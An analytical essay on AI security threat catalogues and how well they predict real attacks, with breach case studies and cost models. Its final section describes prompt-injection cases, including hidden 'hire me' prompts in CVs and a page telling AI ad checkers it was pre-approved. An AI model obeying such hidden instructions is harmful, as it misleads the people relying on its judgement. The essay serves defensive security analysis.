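Some safeguards exist, since MITRE credits Zenity by name in its release notes and OWASP names its sponsors and Wilson's employer. But OWASP's announcement has no breakdown of the practitioners who voted, so readers can't tell whether people who sell AI security ranked the risks differently from people who buy it. Publishing the two groups' votes separately would take little effort and would show whether they did.

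Checks on the evidence are more useful than disclosure alone. MITRE introduced its maturity labels in the same release as the agent techniques. One of those techniques, poisoning an agent's stored memory, was still labeled "demonstrated" in July 2026. A reader can therefore see that MITRE knows of no malicious use, without guessing at Zenity's motives. Excessive agency passes a similar check. Both the incident record and the vote supported its high place, so the case that vendors pushed it up the list is weak.

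Recent critics have mostly made a milder charge than threat inflation. In the version of their article published in 2025, Raff and colleagues write of "purported" real-world attacks, but they object to the cost of hardening models and don't accuse MITRE of exaggerating for gain. Raff works for CrowdStrike and co-author Farris for Booz Allen Hamilton. CrowdStrike is best known for conventional security software, so a suspicious reader could find a motive on this side as well, but that would be no better a reason to dismiss the argument than a motive on the other side.

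In a survey of 302 security leaders by Gartner (2025), 67% said that the new risks from generative AI demanded significant changes to their approach. But Akif Khan, a Gartner analyst, urged restraint, recommending strengthening core controls and adding targeted measures instead of "sweeping changes or isolated investments".

### Understating a threat

People can also make a threat look smaller than the evidence supports, and the same test applies. Princeton CITP's reply describes this happening in companies, where senior managers discount a threat because security staff can't give them hard data about it. A rule that admits only recorded harm would also understate threats when victims don't report attacks.

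The security analysts in Microsoft's 2020 survey generally regarded the risk to machine-learning systems as "futuristic". This was too dismissive, since Tay had been attacked four years earlier and researchers had already beaten a commercial spam filter. But few practitioners had heard of this work, so most of the analysts were probably making an honest error. They were also more accurate about how often such attacks happened than about whether they were possible.

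Citadelo's statement that exploitation of prompt injection is increasingly rare comes closer to failing the test, because Citadelo could have noticed that OWASP's figures can't show a trend. A company that believed the statement might relax its defences.

A harder case is the summary of Gartner's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025), which calls malicious attacks on AI "rare" and internal policy violations more urgent. Two months earlier, Gartner had reported that 32% of the security leaders in its survey had faced an attack through an AI application's prompt in the previous year. The two statements are compatible. Suppose that such attacks strike every organisation independently at the same average rate, *λ* per year. The share with at least one attack is then

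1 − *e*^(−*λ*) = 0.32

which gives a *λ* of about 0.39, or one attack on each organisation every two and a half years. That is rare for a single company, though across 10,000 companies it would mean nearly 4,000 attacks a year. The true rate could be higher if many victims never noticed, or lower if some respondents counted the equivalent of a rattled doorknob.

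## Whether AI threat lists draw attention away from conventional flaws

An accurate list of AI threats could still do harm if companies that followed it left their servers open and their passwords unprotected. This would happen only if security teams had limited attention and published lists influenced where it went. Work on AI-specific entries would also have to replace work on conventional flaws rather than add to it, and the neglect would have to lead to breaches.

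A team's attention is limited, and the conventional flaws in AI products could take up all of its time. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts more than 1,250 CVEs in products from about 50 AI vendors, and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or roughly 50. That percentage is uncertain, partly because Expel accepts demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence, so criminals may never have used some of these flaws. Nine of the ten tools in its table have exactly three such flaws, the same number Expel profiles for each, so the total may partly reflect how many flaws Expel chose to write about. For the tenth tool, Langflow, Expel lists six, while another security company lists twelve. Even so, a team could not sensibly give all 1,250 CVEs equal time, and choosing among them also takes attention.

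### Breaches of AI systems through conventional flaws

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. Its job interface runs code without a login for anyone who can reach it, because Ray's maintainers expected companies to keep it inside a closed network. Many companies put it on the internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed that attackers had taken over thousands of these servers, in a campaign it named ShadowRay (*Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*). The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data.

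*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes other attackers using the same weakness in November 2025. They sent small test jobs across the internet to find servers that would run them, then used Ray's own scheduler to run malicious code on every machine in those servers' clusters. Their mining program took about 60% of the processing power, so that owners would be less likely to notice, and shut down rival gangs' miners. The graphics chips they preferred cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, so a month of mining on one chip would use up $2,000 to $3,000 of someone else's computing. Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. This count covers all the servers attackers could reach, whether or not they took them over, and includes some decoys.

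Neither campaign required deceiving a model. MITRE has recorded the first campaign in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

Langflow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. CISA first added a Langflow flaw to KEV, its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, in May 2025. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a function for checking code would run any code sent to it, without requiring a login. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity report in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that attackers had exploited twelve Langflow flaws by August 2026, eleven of them with no known exploitation before that year. Six of the twelve were in KEV. All twelve are of familiar types, such as missing login checks, code injection and path traversal, in which an attacker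 gets a program to read or write files outside its proper folder.

The newest of the six combined two faults. As SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Tomcat Vulnerabilities* explains, Langflow gave an administrator's token to anyone on the network who requested one, and a function for checking code then ran whatever the holder submitted. Every installation with default settings was vulnerable. IBM released a fix on 17 July, somebody published demonstration code about a week later, and CISA listed the flaw on 4 August. Attackers were getting in through much the same function fifteen months after the first listing.

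Reiter and colleagues, who work for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. They recorded more than 15,000 successful exploits of three of the flaws. One intruder got in eight days after the decoy went online, and later ran a program that collected the decoy's passwords and keys in about 20 seconds. Another mined cryptocurrency, switched off the audit log and began looking for more targets. Because the targets were decoys, these attacks show how actively attackers were trying, but not how many companies they harmed. VulnCheck could see only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet.

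Attackers have also targeted other tools found in AI infrastructure besides Langflow. eSecurity Planet reports that CISA's September additions included flaws in two of them, Kestra and Starlette, after attacks on AI gateways that involved stolen credentials and cryptomining.

The breaches at companies that host models affected more people outside the AI industry. Fireworks AI has more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, criminals stole billing information from it, along with keys that let programs access other systems, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Later that month, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets. The thieves used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter Uber's account, and notices in three US states list at least 7,870 people affected, according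 to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The intruders also read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces at Notion, a workplace software company, according to Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Fireworks suspects a group that practises "LLMjacking", stealing access to AI models to use or sell it. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes other hackers harvesting access tokens for the same purpose. Access to AI models is a new target, but these criminals get it with stolen credentials, as they would with any other target.

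Customers' prompts are valuable too. Dragos, an industrial security company, put unique web addresses and decoy credentials into about two million prompts and sent them to popular AI services. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that outsiders later opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins and partly to providers handling data carelessly or without authorisation, so the result does not measure crime alone. But The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers stealing prompts from three hosting companies. A customer whose own application was immune to prompt injection would still have lost prompts this way.

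These cases show that attackers regularly break into AI systems through conventional flaws, but not that such breaches outnumber AI-specific attacks, because conventional breaches are much easier to count. Laws required Uber to notify state authorities, and software flaws get CVE numbers. No comparable process records incidents in which an email assistant follows a stranger's instructions.

### What testers find

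Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products. It concluded that nobody needs to compute gradients to break an AI system, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues. It also concluded that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. Suppose an internal program has a faulty function that only a skilled intruder could reach. If the company lets a mail assistant call that function, a stranger may be able to reach it by sending an email. Testers could miss the fault if they tested only the model, or might consider it minor if they tested only the program.

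The red team had its targets' cooperation, so its experience shows what would work against these products and not what criminals do.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most frequent problems were denial of service, poor checking of inputs, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. The suggested remedies include ordinary software updates. This result is partly due to the method, which relied on records of software vulnerabilities. Such records are poorly suited to describing a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, and the vulnerable components included the Linux kernel and a text editor. Foundjem and colleagues also call for security frameworks specific to machine learning, so they evidently see no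 conflict between developing these and fixing conventional flaws.

### Whether the lists cause the neglect

Lists seem to influence at least some companies, since Respan describes extra work caused by the renumbering of OWASP's list.

Indirect evidence also suggests that knowing about AI security changes little. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* used its 2023 survey of 271 practitioners to look for factors associated with tighter access to models and data. Neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of AI security was statistically significantly related to any of the practices it examined. If knowledge doesn't affect who can access the training data, a list that supplies knowledge may have little effect either.

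The result is weaker than it sounds. Because the researchers tested 56 combinations, they counted a correlation only if its *p*-value was below 0.05 / 56, or about 0.0009. With roughly 200 complete responses, a correlation smaller than about 0.23 would have failed that test, so the survey could easily have missed a modest influence. Access may also depend mainly on the business. A company that sells answers from its model has to let customers query it, however much its engineers know. The survey closed in July 2023, so it could not measure the influence of later lists.

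It is harder to show that AI threat lists draw attention away from conventional flaws, because the breaches have other explanations. Ray's maintainers disputed that the open interface was a flaw, so most static scanning tools did not alert developers to it, according to Oligo Security. Even an engineer who had never heard of prompt injection would have received no warning. The number of exposed servers grew enormously after Oligo publicised the problem, probably because many more people had started to use Ray.

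People running Langflow servers had less excuse, because Expel found that all three scanners it checked could detect the six flaws on its list. Hundreds of vulnerable servers were still online. Reiter and colleagues blame fast adoption of new products whose makers overlook basic security, and users who don't follow the setup advice.

Companies neglect the same kinds of flaw in systems unrelated to AI. Many of the flaws CISA added to KEV in 2026 were in network equipment and Microsoft products, and AI threat lists can hardly have caused companies to neglect those.

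Displacement also requires the same people to handle both AI attacks and conventional flaws. In a bank, one team might test the chatbot while another patches the servers, so an extra entry on an AI list would not add to the second team's work. In a start-up, a single engineer may do both, and an afternoon spent on adversarial examples could delay putting a login in front of Ray. Many of the exposed Ray servers belonged to start-ups and research labs, where displacement is most plausible. But the cases don't prove that it happened, which would require comparing what similar companies tested and spent before and after they adopted a list.

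### Excessive agency as a failure of least privilege

The argument assumes that AI-specific and conventional entries compete, and therefore that people can tell them apart. Rich Harang, who works on language-model security, would rename the "excessive agency" entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege" in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He contributed to the list's previous version. Least privilege is the long-established rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. If he is right, the entry's rise to third place in 2026 drew attention to a conventional flaw.

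He is right about most of it. Least privilege deals with excess functions and permissions, but it fits excess independence less neatly. An agent that pays suppliers needs permission to make payments, and it can do serious damage with that permission by paying a false invoice. The usual remedy is to require a second person's approval. Finance departments have also long required this, under a different name.

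Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, raises a better objection to treating this as an old problem. He told ReversingLabs that traditional software is fixed, so people can review it before it runs, whereas an agent's behaviour is new every time and nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, and he thinks restricting agents will stop them from repairing their own security gaps. This objection has some force for an agent with an open-ended job, because the permissions it needs are hard to predict, but little for a mail assistant that only needs to read messages. An agent with enough power to repair a system can also do great damage to that system if someone fools the agent.

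A new name could still help, because many AI developers did not train in security but can recognise "excessive agency" in their own product. The entry also explains the remedy, and Harang praises its advice to give each tool a narrow purpose and the fewest permissions it needs. Someone who reads only the ten titles may miss the connection to older flaws. OWASP has partly dealt with this by mapping the 2026 risks to CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, so readers can look up a problem under its older name.

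The 2025 entry on data and model poisoning is better evidence for the critics. Harang considers access control on training data the most important defence against poisoning, because cleaning the data achieves little if someone can contaminate it again. OWASP did not mention access control in the entry and recommended tracking versions of the data instead. Under sensitive information disclosure, OWASP suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it. Harang objects that this protects data from a dishonest operator but not from a user who gets the model to reveal it by asking. In both cases, a developer could have followed the specialised advice and missed a simpler measure. This is one expert's reading of an edition that OWASP has since replaced, and he still calls the list a net good. But it suggests that an AI list can divert attention through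 the measures it recommends, even if every risk on it belongs there.

The list's own order is mixed evidence on this question. Improper output handling, which closely resembles the old mistake of trusting unchecked input, fell to tenth place in 2026. But one of the entries that overtook it, excessive agency, is also a conventional weakness.

### Conventional security on the AI lists

Defenders of the lists can reply that the lists already include conventional flaws. OWASP has an entry for supply-chain risks, and the techniques that MITRE ATLAS classes as realized include phishing and stolen accounts. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the taxonomy of AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities. The taxonomy's security column begins with software vulnerabilities and supply-chain compromise.

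OWASP's main advice in 2026 is also conventional. It tells developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when an attacker fools the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that this is a question of permissions, which developers can set exactly even though a model's behaviour varies. He would give an agent credentials that allow access only to what it needs, expire quickly and can be revoked.

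Restricting which records an agent can read can limit the damage from injection more than improving its model does. Suppose that an agent can read 100,000 customer records and that one injection in ten succeeds. Each attempt then exposes 10,000 records on average. Training the model until only one injection in a hundred succeeds reduces that average to 1,000. Letting the original agent read only the record of the customer it is serving reduces it to 0.1. The benefit depends on the job, because an agent that compiles sales reports may need all the records at once.

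The same restriction limits the damage a thief can do with a stolen credential, even if the company adopted it because of prompt injection. For this defence, at least, attention to an AI-specific attack does not detract from conventional security.

It would not have prevented all the breaches above. The table also includes Together AI, another hosting company. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an AI coding agent put a credential in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download customers' stored prompts, then tried the passwords and keys found in them. The OWASP entries are the closest matches by subject.

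| Breach | Conventional fault | Closest OWASP entry | Would narrower permissions have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray servers | Job interface on the internet without a login | Supply chain | Only by limiting what intruders could steal afterwards |
| Langflow | Missing login and permission checks | Supply chain | Only by limiting what intruders could steal afterwards |
| Fireworks customers | Stolen credentials | Supply chain | Yes, if each credential had opened fewer accounts |
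| Together AI | Credential in a public repository | Excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure | Yes, if the agent had needed approval to publish code |

Together AI's breach was partly an AI problem and partly a conventional one. The outsider used an ordinary leaked credential, but an AI agent had leaked it, as far as is known without any attacker influencing the agent. Expel warns that attackers could also use prompt injection, an AI-specific attack, to exploit conventional software flaws in LangChain, a framework for building language-model applications. An investigator could reasonably classify such an attack under either heading.

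The supply-chain entry has to cover three of the four breaches, but it gives developers little help in preventing them. Harang describes the 2025 edition's entry as covering software, models, data and even legal risks, with mostly common-sense recommendations. A developer could read it without thinking to check whether strangers can submit jobs to a Ray server.

The NIST taxonomy deliberately leaves such flaws to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a large organisation that uses both, but a small AI company that relied on the NIST taxonomy alone would find nothing in it about the open interface that let attackers into thousands of Ray servers.

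## The case for listing attacks before they are seen

According to MITRE's labels, most techniques in ATLAS have no known malicious use. People who favour listing attacks before they are seen expect criminals to use many of these techniques once AI systems are valuable enough to be worth the effort. They add that a company that waits until then to start building a defence will be exposed until it is finished.

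### When an attack starts to pay

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives a condition for criminals who want money:

average gain − cost > 0

The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Since criminals can usually choose between several crimes, an attack must also be more profitable than the best alternative.

Suppose a gang that attacks hospitals can bring in an average of $200,000 per hospital with ransomware, at a cost of $50,000, or $100,000 by slipping false invoices past a machine-learning fraud detector, at a cost of $60,000. The gang will stay with ransomware because it makes a profit of $150,000, compared with $40,000 for the fraud. But the gang could switch to fraud without anyone improving the attack on the model. If hospitals kept better backups and the average ransom fell to $80,000, ransomware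 would make only $30,000, less than the fraud. If hospitals instead let the detector approve much larger invoices without a human check, the fraud might bring in $220,000, which would raise its profit to $160,000.

The argument for early listing generalises from cases like this. Companies will give AI systems more to do, which will give criminals more to gain from attacking them. Better conventional security will make other crimes less profitable. So criminals will eventually use attacks that researchers have already demonstrated.

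There is good evidence that criminals switch methods when a familiar one is blocked. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, card fraud fell in shops but rose sharply at overseas cash machines and in purchases made without the card present. The banks correctly predicted a drop in UK losses from lost and stolen cards, but they badly underestimated how fast criminals would change tactics.

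Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that AI systems are already high-value targets. Compromising a model once affected a single application, but one model may now support a company's customer service, software development and data analysis. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, represent billions of dollars of research. Gekker and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

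Even Raff and colleagues, who doubt most present threats to models, accept the last steps of the argument. If a company improves only its standard security and its modelling, they write, the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They want some suppliers to act sooner, because a hacker who poisoned a supplier's model could reach every company that builds it into its products.

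However, a more valuable AI system is a better target for every kind of attack. A thief can use a stolen password to take model weights, so the password becomes more valuable as the weights do. Deployment gives attackers more reason to choose AI-specific attacks over other kinds only where they can get something through the model that they can't get as easily another way. This is probably true of an assistant that reads strangers' email and can pay invoices, because anyone can write to it.

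Many attacks that work are never profitable. An earlier paper that Herley co-wrote, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a criminal who guesses passwords from pets' names. A dog's name may occasionally get the criminal into a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Finding the right victims can be just as hard. Suppose one company in 10,000 would be profitable to attack in a certain way, and a criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. By Herley's calculation, the criminal has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, his figures imply that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't. Most of the profitable targets will escape because the criminal can't identify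 them.

But this difficulty shrinks as AI spreads. If one company in 100 were a profitable target, the sign would need to be only about five times as common. Wide adoption of similar AI agents could therefore make an attack profitable even if the gain from each victim stayed the same. AI may also make it cheaper to research individual victims.

An old forecast about Apple's Macs shows how well this kind of reasoning can predict. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), a column in the magazine of the computing association USENIX, recounts that the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used game theory in 2008 to work out when criminals would turn to Macs. He put the threshold at 16.6% of all computers. According to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, this figure assumed that antivirus programs caught about 80% of malware on PCs. A simple rule reproduces it. Let *m* be the Mac share and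 *d* the share of attacks that PC defences stop, and suppose that Macs have no defences. Macs are then the better target when

*m* > (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

The threshold is about 16.7% when *d* is 80% and falls to about 9% when *d* is 90%, so better protection for PCs would put Mac users at risk sooner.

In April 2012, when Macs had a share of only about 11%, a trojan called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them. O'Donnell was right that criminals would target Macs as they became more common, but the criminals came well before Macs reached his threshold. PC defences may have improved by then, and his rule lowers the threshold to 11% if they stop about 88% of attacks. Flashback also used a flaw in Apple's version of Java that other suppliers had fixed in January, so Macs were easier targets than usual that spring.

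### Building a defence before the first attack

Lead time is the interval between listing an attack and its first known malicious use. A company can use it to build a defence if the attack is likely enough to justify the expense.

Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and costs $120,000, and an undefended company loses $50,000 a month once attacks begin. A company that starts building only at the first attack will lose $600,000 by the time the defence is ready, while one that builds early will waste $120,000 if no attack ever comes.

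Let *p* be the chance that the attack comes while the company still uses the system. Building early costs $120,000 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no attack, and $720,000 if there is one, because the company then has to pay for the defence as well. The two choices cost the same on average when

$720,000 × *p* = $120,000

Early work is therefore worthwhile if the chance of attack is above about 17%. In the next table, only the time the defence takes to build changes.

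| Build time | Loss before the defence is ready | Chance of attack above which early work pays |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $600,000 | 17% |
| 6 months | $300,000 | 29% |
| 3 months | $150,000 | 44% |
| 1 month | $50,000 | 71% |

At a 30% chance of attack, waiting costs the company $216,000 on average if the defence takes a year to build, so it should build early. If the defence takes only a month, waiting costs $51,000 on average, and the company should wait.

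These figures assume the lead time is at least as long as the build time. If the first attack came six months after listing, a company that had started its 12-month project at once would still be exposed for six months, and the break-even chance would rise from 17% to 29%. The figures also assume the defence works. If it had only an even chance of stopping the attack, perhaps because criminals used a different version from the one researchers had tested, the break-even chance would double from 17% to 33%. The calculation leaves out the cost of upkeep and assumes the company is among the first victims and can't switch the system off. A company that heard about an attack on somebody else could start building before its own losses began.

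A company can also prepare without building the whole defence. Suppose $10,000 of design work now would cut the later build time from 12 months to six. This would save $300,000 if the attack came, so it is worth doing if the chance of attack is above about 3%. Building the whole defence now is better only if that chance is above about 26%.

Raff and colleagues consider data poisoning unrealistic for most companies, but they still recommend a fairly cheap precaution against it: attaching a cryptographic signature to each training item and its label. The company can then detect any later change to either and return to a clean version. A company that starts signing after an attack benefits much less, because it may no longer know which of its old data are clean.

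Formal models of security spending give some support to waiting. Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and is unsure how much each would cost an attacker. The attacker knows the costs and uses the cheapest attack that makes a profit. Some defenders can invest only once, while others can add defences after seeing what the attacker does.

| Defender's uncertainty | One chance to invest: defences built | Share of rounds with an attack | Can add defences later: defences built at the start | Share of rounds with an attack |
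|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, defenders who could add defences later suffered more attacks than those who could not, but they wasted less of their security spending, so it returned 52.8% compared with 31.2%. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to underinvest until an attack happens. They also find that large up-front costs can make early investment more attractive. Their analysis leaves out the harm that breaches do to the public.

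The defenders in this model already know all 25 attacks and what each defence would cost. Waiting works for them partly because they have, in effect, a complete list. The model therefore supports delaying some of the spending on defences against listed attacks, but not leaving attacks off the list.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a stronger case for reacting. It shows that a defender who responds to attacks can do nearly as well as one who chose the best fixed defence in advance, and it calculates a limit on the difference. This holds even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy, provided that the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest. The result is more reassuring for a company that can move its defences quickly than for one that needs a year to respond, or that might not survive the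 first attack.

### Frameworks that look ahead

In December 2025 Chang and colleagues, writing for Cisco, complained that ATLAS "relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios". They promise to update their own framework as "previously theoretical threats materialize". Their taxonomy began with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques.

The complaint is partly accurate, because even the lowest label in ATLAS requires that somebody has made the technique work, which excludes purely imagined attacks. But the documented attacks in ATLAS include many demonstrations, so MITRE already lists attacks well before any known crime. Cisco's comparison of frameworks is also harsh on ATLAS, giving it no credit for covering agents that work together and use tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents three months earlier. Cisco's own framework is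 the only one that gets full marks in every category.

Scenarios are most useful for systems that few companies run yet. Cisco's entry on introducing a rogue agent into a group of cooperating agents is a reasonable example. But Cisco's appendix lists entries by name and number without labeling the evidence behind them, so direct prompt injection, which MITRE labels as realized, looks no better established there than "decision paralysis attacks".

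Gekker and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several other bodies, used expert judgement to set priorities for the whole field. They ranked 68 possible projects for improving AI security instead of ranking attacks. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and took the average. Seven other experts scored the effort that each project would take, and researchers counted the existing work on it. They then calculated

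cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The project rated most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, with an average score of 46.89. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second with 46.75, and permission frameworks for AI agents came third with 46.00. An open hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although it scored only 8.75 for importance. Neither ranking used a count of attacks.

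The ranking depends heavily on individual scores. After the conversion, one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Experts could leave projects unscored, and the deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people scored it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, it would have dropped from first place to sixth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that results from small groups are sensitive to individual judgements. They also disclose that Irregular sells some of the services the agenda recommends, such as red-teaming and auditing.

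Ranking a deterrence strategy seems to require judgement, since no incident record would show what it was worth, but people can count attacks. If governments and companies carried out the second project on the list, later panels would have better data on attacks.

### A forecast without a date

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can refute a prediction that an event will happen unless it includes a time limit. If criminals have not used an attack by 2030, they may still use it in 2031. He makes a similar criticism of claims about a "sufficiently motivated attacker", since nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. A forecast that attacks will come once AI systems are "worth attacking" has the same fault, because its supporters can always reply that the systems were not yet worth attacking. The word "eventually" in the concession by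 Raff and colleagues is no more precise.

Herley worries about defences that rest on claims nobody can refute, though such claims may still be true. New attacks give people reasons to add defences, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one, so useless measures pile up and nobody has a good way to rank them. Herley also grants that a quiet period does not show that a defence is useless, since passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as those on a ship without them unless the ship sinks.

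His remedy is to state the conditions under which finding no difference would refute the claim. O'Donnell came close by giving a market share, which is why we can tell that he was partly wrong. For prompt injection, a forecaster could predict that if 1,000 companies let email assistants make payments by the end of 2027, at least five thefts through such assistants will become public by the end of 2028. If the companies did so and fewer than five thefts became public, the forecast would be wrong. To conclude that few thefts had occurred, however, the forecaster would also need to know how many victims report them.

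This objection is much weaker against listing an attack than against spending money to defend against it. When a framework lists an attack because researchers made it work, other researchers can check that result by repeating the experiment. A company that wants to spend $120,000 on a defence needs an estimate of how likely the attack is during the life of its system, which the demonstration doesn't provide.

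### The cost of a long list

Adding an entry to a list takes its publisher little work, but other people may have to act on it. If an auditor takes four hours to check one AI system against one entry, checking it against Cisco's 112 subtechniques would take 448 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work, while a list of ten would take one week. At a company with ten AI systems, the longer list would take one person more than two years.

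Chang and colleagues tell organisations not to treat their taxonomy as a static checklist. But they also want standard test suites that cover its techniques and subtechniques, partly so that companies can compare suppliers and show regulators that they have been diligent. Once a customer asks for those results, a supplier will find it difficult to skip an entry, however unlikely the attack. The warning probably won't stop suppliers from treating the taxonomy as a checklist, because they would rather spend time on extra tests than lose a sale.

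A list can demand more than anyone could do even if each item is sensible. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. He suggests that most users ignore a long, unordered list of measures. Professional auditors are less likely to do so, since reading such lists is their job, but they may still have trouble setting priorities. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice for ordinary users mattered most.

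### Whether publication helps attackers

MITRE includes some research in ATT&CK because real attackers often take up new techniques quickly. That is a reason to warn defenders early, but it also suggests that attackers follow published research, and they can read catalogues too.

Most entries probably give attackers little additional help, because researchers have already published the techniques. A catalogue may make a technique easier to find, but a short description is much less useful to a criminal than working code. Chang and colleagues do not try to list procedures, the specific instructions and tools for carrying out an attack, because there are too many and they change too fast. Leaving them out also limits what a criminal can learn, though secrecy was not the reason for doing so.

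The worry is more serious for scenarios that nobody has published before, the kind of entry Cisco finds missing from ATLAS. An early warning could then hurt companies that respond slowly. Suppose the defence again takes 12 months to build, and the list helps criminals find the attack in month 18 instead of month 24. A company that starts building at once is safe either way. A company that starts eight months late finishes in month 20 and suffers two months of attacks, at a cost of $100,000, that it would otherwise have avoided. Publishers can reduce this risk by telling the makers of affected products first.

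### Listing an attack without requiring a defence

A framework could list an attack early, give the evidence for it and let companies decide whether to defend against it. ATLAS's maturity labels already come close to this.

Labels largely solve the problem of irrefutable forecasts when a publisher is deciding which attacks to include. The label "feasible" means that an attack has worked in research, and is not a prediction. But labels don't stop entries from piling up. A technique can move up from "feasible" to "realized", but ten years without a real-world attack would not move it down, because the original experiment would still have worked. The publisher would therefore need a rule for retiring entries, such as removing an attack when companies no longer use the kind of system it targets.

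Labels can also save a lot of audit time. At four hours each, the 143 ATLAS entries in the July 2026 count would take 572 hours to check. An auditor who fully checked only the 57 realized techniques would need 228. But companies might then ignore the other 86, and the early warning would have no effect. As a compromise, an auditor could spend 15 minutes on each of these, asking how long a defence would take to build and whether cheap preparation would shorten that time. This would add about 22 hours. It would also give the company an estimate of build time, which the labels don't provide and which can determine whether waiting is safe.

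Labels do little to reduce the risk of helping attackers. Criminals may even use them to learn which techniques have already worked on realistic systems, so leaving out detailed instructions is better protection.

Rankings by observed exploitation also can't help when a law or contract names attacks without grading the evidence for them, as Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act does.

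## What became of attacks that were listed early

The forecast that attackers will eventually use methods from research has no deadline, but it can be checked against past cases. Framework writers listed several attacks on AI systems years ago, and people have since used some of them outside the laboratory. The lead time for each attack is measured here from its earliest listing in the 2020 matrix, ATLAS or OWASP's list to its first real use. A use is real if there was an attacker and a victim who had not agreed to it, whether or not the attack worked. Pranks count, including the one played on Tay.

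### Prompt injection

Developers began to publicise prompt injection in September 2022. Within days, Twitter users tried it on a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot and got it to take the blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. OWASP published its first list about eleven months later, in August 2023. Steve Wilson's recollection that the risks were purely theoretical in 2023 is therefore slightly too strong, although it may be right about serious crime.

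The indirect form, with instructions hidden in a page or document, is more dangerous because the attacker needs no access to the system. Researchers demonstrated it in early 2023, and OWASP's first list covered it. The known cases over the next two years were mostly minor. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs, website owners who tried to deter scrapers, and scientists who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers. Kaspersky, another security company, had already described hidden prompts in CVs and on websites by August 2024, so the first attempts came at most 12 months after OWASP's listing.

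In December 2025 the same researchers reported a more serious attempt. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained hidden text telling any AI system checking advertisements that a compliance team had already approved the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a trick fooled an ad checker in actual use. It grades attacks by what the attacker wanted, because it can seldom see whether they succeeded. It therefore has good evidence that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection, in the sense that they are attempting it, but not that these attempts have caused losses.

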